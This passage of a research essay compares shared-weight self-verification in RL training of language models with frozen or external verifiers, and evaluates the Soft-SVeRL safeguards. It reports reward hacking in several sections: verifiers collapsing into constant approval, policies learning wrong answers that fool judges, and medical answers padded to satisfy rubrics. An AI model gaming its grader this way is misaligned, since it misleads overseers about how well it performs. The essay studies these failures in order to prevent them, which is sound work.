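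No experiment separates these explanations. Training Qwen3-4B on the length reward alone would take little compute and would show how much its own verdicts contributed.

### The collapse into constant approval

Dash and colleagues also trained Command R7B with shared weights and no safeguards. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. They call this always-yes collapse. The verifier approves nearly every item whatever the response contains, so a bus letter full of slang, with no argument, would get full marks.

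A complete collapse would only stop the learning, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every reward is 1. The 19-point loss therefore probably happened before the collapse was complete, while the verifier still rejected some responses but increasingly the wrong ones.

When one model both writes and grades, the verifier shares the writer's blind spots. If the model classifies "a total no-brainer" as formal English, it will both write the phrase and approve it. The responses the policy is most likely to produce may be exactly those on which the verifier is most overconfident, so accuracy in grading other models' responses doesn't show that it can grade its own.

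*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far a policy can exploit such blind spots. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a checklist, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning so that most of its answers would be wrong. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

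To check whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become harder to detect. Models from other developers also accepted more of them after training, with the rate rising from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using another developer's model as the verifier therefore doesn't remove the problem.

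The gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points when the policy could reason and started out 84% accurate. A policy that rarely makes mistakes has few chances to find one that the grader will accept.

The other cause is specific to shared weights. A policy with a separate verifier can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores higher. When the policy and verifier share weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient towards responses the policy already writes, and the measured reward doesn't show which change raised it.

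It is less obvious how an update would make the verifier lenient. In ordinary GRPO, the reward is a number by the time the weights change, so nothing directly trains the verifier to output "yes". Dash and colleagues say the run optimized the writer and the verifier jointly, which leaves it unclear whether "yes" verdicts themselves earned reward. If they did, the collapse is hardly surprising. Otherwise, the leniency was a side effect of changing weights that both tasks depend on.

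Such side effects can be serious. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied a model that generates images and scores how well they match the prompt. They blocked any direct training of the verifier and compared a frozen verifier with one that shared weights with the generator, in five runs each. Scores on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen verifier and 9.4 with shared weights.

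Chen and Pan also tested the verifier throughout training on a fixed set of good and bad images. Its ability to tell them apart, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.812 to 0.630 when it shared weights with the policy. The frozen verifier stayed at 0.812, but the policy still exploited it. On GenEval, blind spots caused most of the damage, and the changes in the verifier during training added to it. The reward was a single score for each image, so the split between these two causes could be quite different for a checklist.

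### Four safeguards

Dash and colleagues add four safeguards to shared-weight training and call the result Soft-SVeRL. Suppose the model writes a bus letter and grades each constraint eight times:

| Constraint | Yes votes | Verdict | Label saved for replay | Penalty on yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 8 of 8 | Met | Met | Yes |
| Closing phrase | 7 of 8 | Met | Met | Yes |
| Formal tone | 5 of 8 | Not met | None | Yes |
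| Persuasive | 0 of 8 | Not met | Not met | No |

When the verifier votes eight times on each constraint, six votes must be yes for the constraint to count as met. Repeated voting filters out random errors but not errors the model makes consistently, and it takes much more compute. Eight responses with six checklist items each need 48 verdicts with one vote per item and 384 with eight.

The model also trains on a fixed set of responses and checklist questions with known yes/no answers, and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. These labels give the verifier a standard that doesn't depend on its own judgments. But someone has to supply them, so the method still needs some outside help, which the paper lists as a limitation.

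Replay saves the policy's recent responses and trains the verifier on them too, because the labeled responses may look nothing like what the policy writes later in training. The labels for these saved responses come from the verifier's own votes. A checklist item is labeled "met" if at least 75% of the votes are yes, and "not met" if 37.5% or less are. Anything in between is too uncertain to use, so the tone of this letter gets no label.

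A confident mistake can still become a training label. When Chen and Pan repeatedly retrained a frozen verifier on its own labels, each round restored some of its agreement with outside scorers, but the peak correlation dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Soft-SVeRL reduces this risk by mixing replayed examples with examples whose labels are known.

If a response fails any checklist item, training makes the verifier less likely to repeat the yes votes it gave that response. This counteracts the drift towards constant approval and reuses votes already collected to compute the reward.

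However, the penalty can also apply to correct yes votes. The paper describes its targets as items with mixed votes, but the algorithm only requires that the item has at least one yes vote and the response isn't a complete success. For this letter, the penalty therefore applies to the word limit, which got eight correct yes votes, while replay rewards the verifier for saying yes to the same item. Too strong a penalty could teach the verifier to reject constraints that responses meet.

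Dash and colleagues justify the penalty with a derivation. They imagine a policy that is already optimal for the verifier's reward $R$, subject to a cost for drifting from a reference model. They then ask how to change the verifier so that this policy becomes more likely to write known good responses. The answer is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\nabla R] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla R]$$

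where $\nabla R$ is the change to the verifier's weights that would raise a response's reward. The first term raises the rewards of good responses, and the second lowers those of whatever the policy typically writes. The penalty roughly imitates the second term but applies it only to failed responses, since lowering every reward would also punish successes. The actual training had no cost for drifting, so the derivation motivates the penalty without proving that it works.

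### How much the safeguards achieve

Each row of this table changes one thing from the row above, and every trained policy had 100 steps:

| Setup | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Labeled verdicts, three votes, penalty weight of 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Replay added | 76.27 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02 |

The total gain is 3.1 points. Each change adds less than a point, or about four of IFEval's 541 prompts, so the ranking of the safeguards could be due to chance. Dash and colleagues don't describe a run that leaves out only the penalty or only the labeled verdicts, so it isn't clear that both are necessary.

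External verifiers did better, with gains of 10.3 and 11.1 points, but those runs lasted 500 steps. A fairer comparison is with the 20B verifier's gain of 8.5 points after 200 steps. If that gain had built up evenly, it would have been about 4.3 points at step 100, and perhaps more, since improvement is often fastest at the start. Self-grading was therefore probably behind, though by less than the gap in final scores.

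A bigger uncertainty is whether the safeguards would keep working in longer training. The unprotected run lasted 400 steps, but the protected runs lasted only 100, so they had less time to collapse. Training on labeled verdicts may also account for most of the benefit, by making Command R7B a better verifier. A test with a frozen copy, trained on the same labels and given eight votes, would show whether sharing weights helped in any way besides saving computing resources.

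### A long run without a collapse

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with shared weights for about 1,250 steps and saw no collapse. It answered medical questions and graded itself with weighted yes/no rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 then scored the policies on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions kept out of training:

| Verifier during training | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
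| No training | 14.7% |
| Frozen Qwen3-32B | 44.6% |
| Shared weights | 48.6% |
| Shared weights, more random grading | 50.0% |

The model's agreement with physicians' verdicts didn't decline during self-graded training either. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that shared weights always ruin the verifier. The model was much larger than Command R7B and had expert rubrics, and either difference could explain why its agreement didn't decline.

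The self-graded policy's lead over the policy with a frozen verifier is less convincing. The self-graded policy wrote longer answers and reached the length limit sooner. Its answers became more complete but less concise and readable. Other rubric-trained policies learned to pad their medical answers in much the same way. HealthBench Hard uses the same kind of rubric as the training data, so it may reward some of that padding.

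Ye and colleagues also added 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data. This raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's score from 35.4% to 38.0%, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, but lowered Qwen3-32B's own score. Labeled verdicts may therefore help most when the model starts out as a poor grader.

### Evidence from outside the model

Zhou found a remedy that needs no labels, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling it to recompute the answer without making it commit first didn't help. Some checklist items allow something similar. If the instruction requires a particular closing phrase in a letter, the verifier could write down that phrase before looking at the letter. This doesn't work for items that ask for a persuasive argument, because there is no single correct answer to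 commit to.

Freezing the verifier partway through training is simpler but leaves its blind spots in place. A frozen verifier also grows less accurate as the policy changes. In Chen and Pan's experiments, its correlation with outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

They therefore freeze the verifier after 250 steps and send one image in sixteen to outside scorers, concentrating on images that the current weights rate much higher than the frozen ones do. The resulting policies beat those trained with outside scores for every image, on two benchmarks and with two generators. A checklist version could send a stronger verifier only the letters on which the current model gives more yes verdicts than its frozen copy, but nobody has tested this on instruction following.
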